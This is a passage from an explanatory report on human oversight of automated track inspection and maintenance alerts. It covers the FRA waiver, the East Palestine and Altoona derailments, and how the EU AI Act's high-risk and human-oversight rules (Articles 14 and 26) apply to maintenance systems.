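| Time to deal with other geometry defects found by machine | – | 72 hours | 24 hours |

The request would have cut the minimum number of visual inspections from about 104 a year to 24, a 77% reduction. The decision allows the minimum to be halved to 52.

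The difference matters most for defects that the machine cannot detect, such as a failing tie. The table shows how long such a defect would remain in the track, on average, before an inspector found it, assuming that inspections are evenly spaced and that the defect can appear at any time.

| Visual inspections | If the inspector always notices it | If the inspector notices it half the time |
|---|---|---|
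| Twice a week | 2 days | 5 days |
| Once a week | 3.5 days | 10.5 days |
| Twice a month | 8 days | 23 days |

For a tie that rots over several years, an extra week hardly matters. For a joint bar that has just cracked, it might.

The FRA chose weekly inspections because they were the most common arrangement in the test programmes, and it wanted to see them in wider use before allowing fewer inspections. It will consider a further reduction after the first year. Weekly inspection also had a precedent on three commuter railroads, which had operated for years with one visual inspection a week and a geometry measurement every quarter. They did so under waivers, the oldest from 1974, and only the Long Island Rail Road still has one in force.

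The FRA's waiver limits each group of lines that a railroad reports together to 2 geometry defects and 0.1 multiclass drop defects per 100 miles tested. If a group exceeds either limit, the railroad must return to the ordinary inspection schedule the following week and stay on it until the group's defect rates are back within the limits. The AAR had wanted a two-month grace period.

The second limit, 0.1 per 100 miles, allows only one defect per 1,000 miles. A railroad that finds a single multiclass drop defect in a 400-mile group has a rate of 0.25 and must restore the inspections. In a 2,000-mile group, it could find two without having to restore them. Larger groups therefore make the rate steadier, but one bad stretch can end the railroad's relief on all 2,000 miles. Railroads choose their own groups and can change them only once a year.

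The FRA also forbids railroads from imposing a low speed limit along a whole line just before the measuring train arrives, then lifting it afterwards without repairing anything. Fewer measurements count as defects under a lower speed limit, so the agency would treat this as attempted manipulation of the data.

These limits are an incomplete safeguard when railroads cut inspections, because they count only geometry defects, which the machine finds well, and not failing ties, blocked drains or worn switches. A line could stay well within both limits while these other defects accumulated between less frequent inspections. The monthly reports must list the defects that inspectors find by eye, so the FRA could look for an increase, but an increase would not automatically restore the inspections.

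### Who verifies the machine's findings

The argument was about independent inspections, but the waiver also requires people to check every machine finding. A trained and qualified person first reviews the data. Any measurement outside the limits counts as a defect unless this reviewer judges it an error. The FRA's example is an apparent jump in gauge at a frog, the part of a switch where one rail crosses another. The reviewer can recognise the jump as harmless by comparing the measurement with the chart.

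The railroad must then verify every remaining defect in the field and report the inspector's measurement along with the machine's. It can protect trains before finishing this visit, for instance by lowering the speed limit. Acting first avoids the problem in the cost rule where a fault gets worse while it waits for a technician. Reporting both measurements also lets the FRA compare them, although a small difference would not prove the machine wrong, since the inspector may measure the track without a train on it.

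However, the 24-hour deadline starts when the reviewer validates the data, not when the train passes over the defect. If a train measures a line on Monday and the reviewer validates the data on Thursday, the railroad has until Friday to act. The FRA requires prompt review without unreasonable delay but sets no limit in hours. Human verification can therefore slow the response to a real defect, especially if one reviewer handles data from many trains.

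The FRA may run its own measuring vehicles on the same lines and compare the results to find out what the machine misses. This serves a similar purpose to the random audits of unflagged equipment discussed earlier, although a second geometry system would also miss problems with ties and drains.

### What the test programmes could and couldn't show

The test programmes should have provided evidence for this. The Federal Railroad Administration (2021) reports that each was designed to test whether automated measurement could justify fewer visual inspections, and that track geometry had not caused a derailment on any of the test lines by then. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because such derailments are rare on any particular stretch of track, and geometry is what the machines measure most closely.

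A spokesman for the AAR, which represents the railroads, told FreightWaves that automated inspection had in some cases reduced geometry defects by 90%. More frequent testing could produce a fall of that size by itself. In a hypothetical example, 12 geometry defects develop each year on every 100 miles of a line, and each remains until a machine finds it and a crew repairs it. A yearly test finds 12 defects per 100 miles, while a monthly test finds about one. The number of defects found per mile tested is 92% lower with monthly testing, although the track deteriorates just as fast.

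A defect now remains in the track for about two weeks on average instead of six months, and far fewer defects are present at any time. But the railroad in this example has not changed its visual inspections, so this improvement doesn't show whether it could safely reduce them.

To separate the two effects, a railroad would have to compare four kinds of similar line:

| | Full visual inspection | Reduced visual inspection |
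|---|---|---|
| Ordinary measurement | Starting point | Effect of fewer inspections alone |
| Frequent measurement | Effect of more measurement alone | The waiver |

The relevant comparison for the waiver is between the two cells in the bottom row. The Fifth Circuit described the choice the same way, because railroads may already measure as often as they like without permission. The test programmes provided little evidence about that row because each used a slightly different schedule and, as the Federal Railroad Administration acknowledged in its December decision, several railroads never cut visual inspections below the legal minimum. The agency concluded only that frequent measurement had potential safety benefits and that a fuller assessment needed more data.

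Defects therefore most likely fell because railroads measured the track more often and repaired what they found. Fewer human inspections could have contributed only indirectly, for example if inspectors used the saved time to examine riskier places or make repairs. None of the published results isolates that effect.

The 2025 waiver may produce better evidence, but it has no control group either. Railroads choose which lines to include, and their annual reports will compare each line with its own condition just before the waiver. The FRA has recognised the old problem, so railroads must report how much they actually reduced visual inspections, and the agency will not accept data from lines without a reduction as evidence that a reduction is safe. Railroads may also propose measures to test the AAR's claims that the waiver leads to earlier detection, fewer injuries and more efficient work,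 but they do not have to.

### The case for fewer inspections and the case against

The railroads argue that a fixed schedule uses inspectors' time poorly, because an inspector who covers a sound line twice a week finds little and could do more good at a troublesome switch. Walking or driving along a live railway is also dangerous, so fewer visits should mean fewer injuries. The Association of American Railroads adds on its website that many inspection rules are more than half a century old and predate these systems. It proposes using the new tools alongside targeted visual inspections. The railroads want to be judged by derailments rather than by the number of inspections.

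The unions also want the technology, because they accept that it finds defects people miss. They want railroads to measure track geometry more often than the waiver requires, without cutting visual inspections. Track inspectors who wrote to the FRA stressed what an experienced person notices at switches and other complicated trackwork. Their unions questioned how well the automated systems had performed in the tests and feared that the waiver would disrupt cooperation between track workers and signal maintainers.

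On the existing evidence, the unions' proposal is safer, since it keeps the proven benefit and gives nothing up. But it also costs more, and the railroads could reply that money spent on unproductive inspections can't be spent on repairs. That is a fair point if they do spend the savings on repairs or riskier places, but the FRA does not require them to.

Inspectors with too much track to cover are also a problem for both sides. In September 2021 an Amtrak passenger train derailed at Joplin, Montana, killing three people and injuring 49. The Independent's *Rail regulators accused of ignoring safety recommendations after shocking number of accidents* reports that the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal body that investigates major transport accidents, partly blamed worn rail and other track defects. The investigators thought BNSF's inspector had probably missed the defects because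 of his workload. They also criticised the FRA for setting no workload limits, despite their repeated recommendations to do so after earlier accidents.

Joplin supports the unions' view that human inspection needs more resources, but it shows that a required inspection can still miss dangerous defects. Halving the number of visits could help if inspectors had twice as long for each one. If the railroad instead gave each inspector twice as much track, the inspections would be just as hurried and half as frequent. None of the waiver's conditions limits how much track one person covers. A hazard analysis for the Federal Railroad Administration also recommends precautions for both purely visual inspection and inspection with automation.

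### CSX, Norfolk Southern and the Altoona derailments

CSX announced that it would start using the waiver on 1 July 2026, on more than 4,500 miles of track, including busy parts of its East Coast route. According to FreightWaves, CSX planned to use nine unstaffed boxcars with measuring equipment, two traditional geometry cars and one locomotive-mounted system.

A series of derailments near Altoona, Pennsylvania, drew more attention to Norfolk Southern's use of the waiver. WPSU's *See video* (2026) reports that about 65 cars derailed there on 6 February, 17 on 7 March and 12 on 11 August. A fourth derailment followed on 23 October. According to the track workers' union, the waiver has covered the line since 2 August, after the first two derailments and before the other two.

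The timing of the August and October derailments does not show that the waiver caused them. Norfolk Southern told the Altoona Mirror that it had not reduced visual inspections in the region and was using automated inspection only to supplement them. If that is correct, a reduction in visual inspections under the waiver cannot explain the derailments. The claim should be checkable against the company's monthly reports to the FRA, which must list the date and place of every visual inspection.

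Norfolk Southern had attributed one of the first two derailments to a mechanical problem and the other to the track. In August it was still looking into the third, which the safety board was not investigating. The Altoona Mirror's *Joyce wants answers on string of railroad mishaps* (2026) reports that after the fourth, Representative John Joyce asked the company and the FRA why there had been so many. Until investigators establish the causes, the derailments are not evidence for either side of the inspection dispute.

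Norfolk Southern's caution also limits what the FRA can learn. A line with extra measurement and full visual inspection (the bottom left cell of the table above) would be a useful comparison for a similar line with fewer inspections, but the FRA cannot tell from that line alone what the visual inspections contribute.

### The hot bearing before East Palestine

Railways also have systems that raise alerts for a person to check. Hot bearing detectors beside the track measure the temperature of wheel bearings as a train passes. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a detector can send an audible alarm to the train's crew and an alert to technicians who monitor the network from a desk.

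On 3 February 2023, a bearing on the 23rd car of a Norfolk Southern freight train failed at East Palestine, Ohio, and the train derailed with hazardous chemicals on board. The safety board's preliminary report, published that month, gives the readings from the last three detectors the train passed, in degrees Fahrenheit above the surrounding air temperature.

| Detector | Miles since the previous detector | Bearing temperature |
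|---|---|---|
| Sebring | – | 38°F |
| Salem | 11 | 103°F |
| East Palestine | 19 | 253°F |

Norfolk Southern's rules required crews to stop and inspect a bearing at 170°F, and to remove the car from the train above 200°F. Crews also had to stop if one bearing was at least 115°F hotter than its partner on the same axle. At Sebring and Salem, the bearing was below all these limits. The Salem reading produced only a low-priority alert for the railroad's staff, so the crew received no instruction to stop.

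The train then travelled 19 miles to the next detector, a trip of about 25 minutes at 47 miles per hour, roughly its speed when it derailed. By then the bearing was far hotter than the highest limit. The detector sounded a critical alarm and the crew braked, but the train derailed before they could stop and inspect it.

Only the desk staff could have acted on the Salem reading in time. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Summary Report HQ-2023-1813* (2024) names the failed bearing as the probable cause and finds that the desk's procedures and staffing level may have contributed.

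The bearing had warmed by 65°F in the 11 miles before Salem, or about 6°F per mile. At that rate, it would have reached the 170°F limit after roughly another 11 miles, well before the next detector. Comparing the two readings would have given a reviewer a reason to contact the crew that the 103°F reading alone did not, although two readings are a weak basis for a forecast and many warm bearings cool down again.

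The desk's evidence was also less reliable than it seemed. The safety board concluded in its 2024 final report that such detectors are likely to show misleadingly low temperatures for a failing bearing. The low readings, the railroad's procedures and the distance between detectors together left the crew too little warning. A reviewer who carefully checked the Salem reading against the limits would have found it below them and still been wrong about the bearing.

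A railroad could lower the limits, but it would then stop more trains with sound bearings. Under the cost rule, even weak evidence can justify those extra stops when a failure is very expensive. A derailment at New Castle, Pennsylvania, later in 2023 injured nobody, but Norfolk Southern put the damage to its equipment and track at about $6.1 million. If stopping a train to inspect a bearing cost $2,000, an invented figure, and always prevented the derailment, stopping would be worth the money for any reading that preceded such a derailment at least once in about 3,000 cases.

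At New Castle, the detector itself was at fault. The NTSB found that it had been miswired. It also found problems with the crew's performance and with procedures at the same monitoring desk. Federal rules did not require railroads to test or inspect these detectors.

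## Does the EU AI Act require a technician to confirm each recommendation?

The EU AI Act does not require a technician to confirm each maintenance recommendation, whereas the American track waiver requires a person to check every defect that the measuring train reports. The Act requires human oversight only of "high-risk" AI systems, and most maintenance alerts probably fall outside that category. Even for a high-risk system, people must be able to understand, override and stop it, but no one has to sign off each recommendation.

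The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended the 2024 Act in July 2026, changing which systems count as high-risk, how the Act treats machinery and when the high-risk duties begin.

### When is a maintenance system high-risk?

The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives two ways in which an AI system can be high-risk. The first covers products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as lifts, machinery and aircraft. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment before it goes on sale. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III. The use closest to maintenance is critical infrastructure, which includes safety components used to run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

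For most maintenance systems, both routes depend on the meaning of "safety component", which the Omnibus redefined. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them. The new text excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of matters such as performance, efficiency, convenience and quality control, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

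The European Commission prefers a narrow reading of the failure test. Alongside examples about road traffic, it describes a predictive maintenance system for infrastructure that is one of a range of safety measures. It concludes that this system "merely helps prevent failures" and is not a safety component. A broader reading could cover a large share of maintenance alerts, because a predictive system that misses a fault has arguably malfunctioned, and some missed faults injure people.

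Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* gives a contrasting example. Software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently is a safety component, whatever its maker calls it, because a failure could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide. The difference is probably that this software controls the flame, so its failure creates a danger, whereas a failed maintenance alert misses a danger that already exists and that other safeguards may still catch.

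That argument is weaker if the operator removes the other safeguards. An operator that stops scheduled inspections because it trusts the alerts may have no other way to catch a fault the system misses. The Commission's example does not settle that case.

The provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, also influences the classification by how it describes the system. According to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the intended purpose includes what the provider writes in instructions and sales material. A provider that advertises its software for preventing transformer fires is more likely to have a high-risk system than one that sells the same software for reducing repair bills.

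Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, so adding a technician does not change the classification. The Act requires oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider cannot use that oversight to escape the category. Under EASA's approach to software tools, by contrast, full and independent human verification may remove the need to qualify the tool.

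### Four examples

The table applies these rules to four hypothetical systems. Article 14 sets out what human oversight must make possible, and Article 26 covers the duties of the organisation that uses the system.

| System | Safety component? | Do Articles 14 and 26 apply directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Alert that a factory pump's bearing is wearing out | Probably not | No |
| Alert that a power-grid transformer needs repair | Probably not | No |
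| AI that stops a press when it detects a worker's hand | Yes | No, machinery law applies |
| AI safety component in an aircraft or train | Yes | No, aviation or rail law applies |

The factory uses the pump alert to avoid lost production. If the system misses a worn bearing, the line stops but nobody gets hurt. If the pump moved a toxic liquid and nothing else would warn of a leak, the alert could be a safety component. Even then, the special rules for machinery would apply because the pump is machinery.

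The transformer is part of the electricity supply, which Annex III covers, but an alert that helps engineers plan repairs resembles the Commission's example of infrastructure maintenance. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* likewise reports that the draft guidelines exclude systems that only inform or support people and have no direct protective function. Articles 14 and 26 would apply in full if the AI disconnected the transformer to prevent a fire, because it would then have a direct safety function. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page treats an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as high-risk for the same reason.

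A provider may still claim an exemption for an Annex III system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it only prepares material for a human assessment. The provider must document its reasons and register the system.

The press is the clearest case, because its AI is there to protect the worker. That AI is high-risk if the press needs a third-party conformity assessment. According to Mondaq's account of the draft guidelines, a manufacturer cannot avoid the high-risk category by assessing its own machine against official standards, even where it is allowed to do so.

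Until July 2026, the Act's high-risk duties were due to apply directly to the press. The Omnibus then moved machinery from Section A of Annex I, where those duties apply directly, to Section B, where they mostly do not. Instead, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the Act's design requirements, including Article 14, but the list of provisions to carry over does not include Article 26. The press's manufacturer will therefore have to design for oversight, but the factory that uses the press will not have Article 26's duties.

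Aviation and rail were already in Section B. When the Commission writes certain aviation rules for AI safety components, it must take the Act's design requirements "into account", a looser instruction than the one for machinery. The Omnibus extended this instruction to more parts of aviation law, and EASA's proposal is meant to help turn it into detailed rules. Rail products also remain under their own sector's law, and the EU expects to add corresponding requirements to that law later. The entry on critical infrastructure lists road traffic but not railways or aviation.

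Articles 14 and 26 therefore apply directly to few of the systems maintenance technicians work with. The main candidates are AI systems that protect people or property in the supply of power, gas, heating and water, and safety components of products still in Section A. Lifts are one such product, and Mondaq reports that the draft guidelines count the software that times their doors as a safety component.

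### When the duties begin

The duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The European Parliament and Council postponed these dates by sixteen and twelve months, respectively, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Many older systems will be exempt from the duties for longer. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that system without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. A transformer protection system first sold in 2026 could therefore still be on sale in 2029. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A provider may retrain its model on new inspection results, so a buyer should ask whether the provider would treat that as a significant change.

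Organisations that provide or use AI, including for ordinary maintenance alerts, must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. The Act, as amended by the Omnibus, states that they need not guarantee any particular level of literacy.

### What Article 14 requires

Suppose a grid company uses a high-risk AI system that recommends disconnecting a transformer when it detects signs of an approaching fire, and an engineer in the control room decides what to do. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables the engineer to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The right-hand column gives possible applications that are not from the Act.

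| What the engineer must be able to do | Possible application to the transformer |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems | The manual states which transformer types the provider never tested, and the screen shows when a sensor has failed |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Training includes recommendations that turned out to be wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | The screen makes clear whether "80%" is the chance of a fire today or this month |
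| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The engineer can keep the transformer connected, or reconnect it |
| Intervene or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Stopping the AI leaves the ordinary protective switches working |

The provider can build these measures into the system, specify measures for the user to carry out, or do both. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

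On automation bias, the Act requires only that people can remain aware of it. The warning in the recruitment experiment did not measurably improve choices, but seeing the aid fail once did help in the life-support experiment. A provider that wants to reduce errors should therefore probably let engineers practise on wrong recommendations.

The Act also requires that the engineer be able to reject any recommendation, but it does not require the engineer to confirm each one before the system acts. If a fault is growing fast, waiting for confirmation could increase the risk that oversight is meant to reduce. The grid company could instead let the system disconnect the transformer at once and have the engineer review the decision afterwards. This may be safer if a needless disconnection would do little harm, but not if it would cut off a hospital.

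Article 14 strictly requires human confirmation only for remote biometric identification, such as identifying people at a distance by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. This rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. Legislators did not write a similar rule for all high-risk systems, which is good evidence that sign-off on every maintenance alert is one possible measure among several.

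### What Article 26 requires

The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, also has duties under the Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

For the grid company, competence would mean that the engineer understands both transformers and the software. Authority would mean that the engineer can override a recommendation at any hour without first finding a manager. The Act does not define "support", but it would be hard to argue that an engineer without enough time to look at the evidence has it.

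The company must also follow the provider's instructions, which could make confirmation compulsory. If the instructions require an engineer to verify every recommendation before anyone acts on it, the company has to arrange that. Otherwise, it is free to decide how to organise its staff to carry out the oversight measures the provider has specified. A buyer should therefore read the instructions before signing the contract, since a provider might add a confirmation step mainly to protect itself from blame.

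Other duties concern the system as a whole. The company must monitor the system's performance, make sure any data the company controls are relevant and representative, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If the company has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also tell affected workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at work.

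For high-risk systems in Section A products, the Commission can limit Article 14 duties that the product's own safety law already covers at least as well. This power does not extend to Article 26.

### Guidelines and standards

The Commission published its draft guidelines on classification on 19 May 2026 and consulted on them until 23 July. Its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page still listed them as a draft in early September. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Some of the classifications above could therefore change.

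These guidelines cover which systems are high-risk but don't describe good oversight. The amended Act also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on how to apply Articles 14 and 26. In the meantime, AESIA, Spain's supervisory agency for AI, has published its own guide to Article 14.

European standards bodies are writing technical standards for high-risk systems. Once the EU has published a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it will be presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. In May 2026, Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) listed three standards available as drafts for public comment, covering risk management, cybersecurity and quality management. Most of the others were still in preparation. None of the three drafts was about human oversight, so providers could not yet consult an official standard on how much checking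 is enough.

### Does a signature count as oversight?

The high-risk duties do not apply yet, so no court has had to decide whether a technician's signature satisfies them. The wording of Article 14 suggests that a signature is not enough, because the article requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and a signature shows only that a named person approved the result.

Staffing figures alone can show that technicians don't have time to inspect every alert. Suppose a technician receives 40 alerts in an eight-hour shift and has to sign off each one. If a proper inspection takes 45 minutes, the technician can complete ten and must sign off the other 30 without one, however competent and conscientious they are.

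Oversight can also be effective without a technician approving each alert. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW institute in Germany, includes adjusting an algorithm's risk settings in his basic definition of oversight. An engineer who reviews a month of results and raises a threshold that was set too low may prevent more errors than a technician who approves alerts one at a time. Walter also warns against treating human oversight as a cure-all.

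### Can oversight make a bad system look acceptable?

Ben Green makes the best-known case against relying on requirements for human oversight in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, so the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable without fixing them. An agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, that person takes the blame instead of the agency or the vendor.

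The same argument applies to a workshop. A vendor whose alerts are mostly false could tell customers that a technician always checks them. The vendor could then keep selling the system while its customers spend time inspecting sound parts. If a technician wrongly clears a faulty part, the mistake is recorded as human error, even though the system's many false alerts may have taught the technician to expect no fault.

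Besides human oversight, the Act sets other requirements for high-risk systems, including accuracy, robustness and risk management. Article 14's oversight requirement is aimed especially at risks that remain after the provider has met these. The draft guidelines also prevent a provider from using human involvement to avoid the high-risk category. These provisions answer much of Green's objection for high-risk systems, but not for ordinary maintenance alerts, which are subject to neither the oversight requirement nor the others.

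Another reply is that even poor oversight may be better than none. In the Michigan unemployment system, for example, the error rate was lower in cases that a person had reviewed. For maintenance, however, the cost rule shows that a check can also make decisions worse.

Green was also writing about government decisions. A technician who physically inspects a part often has a better chance of catching an error than a caseworker who sees only the file the algorithm used, so Green's criticism applies more strongly to desk reviews than to physical inspections.

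Article 26 partly addresses blame by placing the duties on the organisation. After an accident, a technician who had 12 minutes per alert could argue that the employer failed to provide the necessary support. But the article does not protect that technician from discipline, and it does not apply to most maintenance alerts.

Green proposes requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works, and letting the public review this case before the agency adopts the system. Public review makes little sense for a factory's pumps, but the evidence requirement is still sensible, and an operator could meet it without waiting for a law or a standard.

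### What evidence an operator could keep

The override rate, the share of recommendations that technicians reject, is easy to record but hard to interpret alone. The table shows what an operator could expect from four technicians who receive alerts with a precision of 40%. As in earlier examples, an inspection confirms 80% of real faults and clears 90% of false alerts. The last two columns show how the technicians would do on planted test cases that they could not tell from genuine alerts.

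| What the technician does | Override rate | Planted false alerts rejected | Planted real faults confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspects every item | 62% | 90% | 80% |
| Inspects half and confirms the rest unseen | 31% | 45% | 90% |
| Confirms everything unseen | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Rejects 62% at random without looking | 62% | 62% | 38% |

An override rate near zero would be a clear warning here, because most of the alerts are false. But the first and last technicians have the same override rate, although the first inspects everything and the last inspects nothing. The operator can use planted cases to tell them apart. It needs to plant both faults and false alerts, because the technician who confirms everything gets a perfect score on planted faults. It also needs a fair number of cases. With ten planted false alerts, the careful technician would reject about nine and the random one about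 six, a gap that could easily be due to luck.

The expected override rate depends on the system's precision. If 95% of alerts were correct and inspections confirmed 95% of real faults, a careful technician would reject only about 9% of alerts. An authority that demanded a high override rate as proof of independence would push technicians to reject good advice.

Time per check can show that an inspection did not happen. If a technician closes an alert 40 seconds after opening it and the machine is at the other end of the plant, nobody went to look. A long time proves less, because the technician may have been waiting for a ladder or, like some people in the life-support experiment, may have looked without taking in what was there. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green as saying that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule.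 So besides recording how long each check took, the operator should compare the time available with the time an inspection needs.

The six-month minimum for logs may be too short for this evidence. If an alert predicts a failure within a year, the operator cannot know after six months whether a technician was right to clear the part. The operator should keep the alert, the technician's finding and the part's later history together at least until the prediction period ends.

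The operator could also use these records to surveil technicians. If it punishes them for slow checks or unusual override rates, they will learn to produce acceptable numbers. If it builds an AI tool to rate technicians from the records, that tool could be high-risk and need formal oversight under the Act, even if the maintenance alerts do not. Annex III also covers employment, and Data Protection Report gives performance management as an example.
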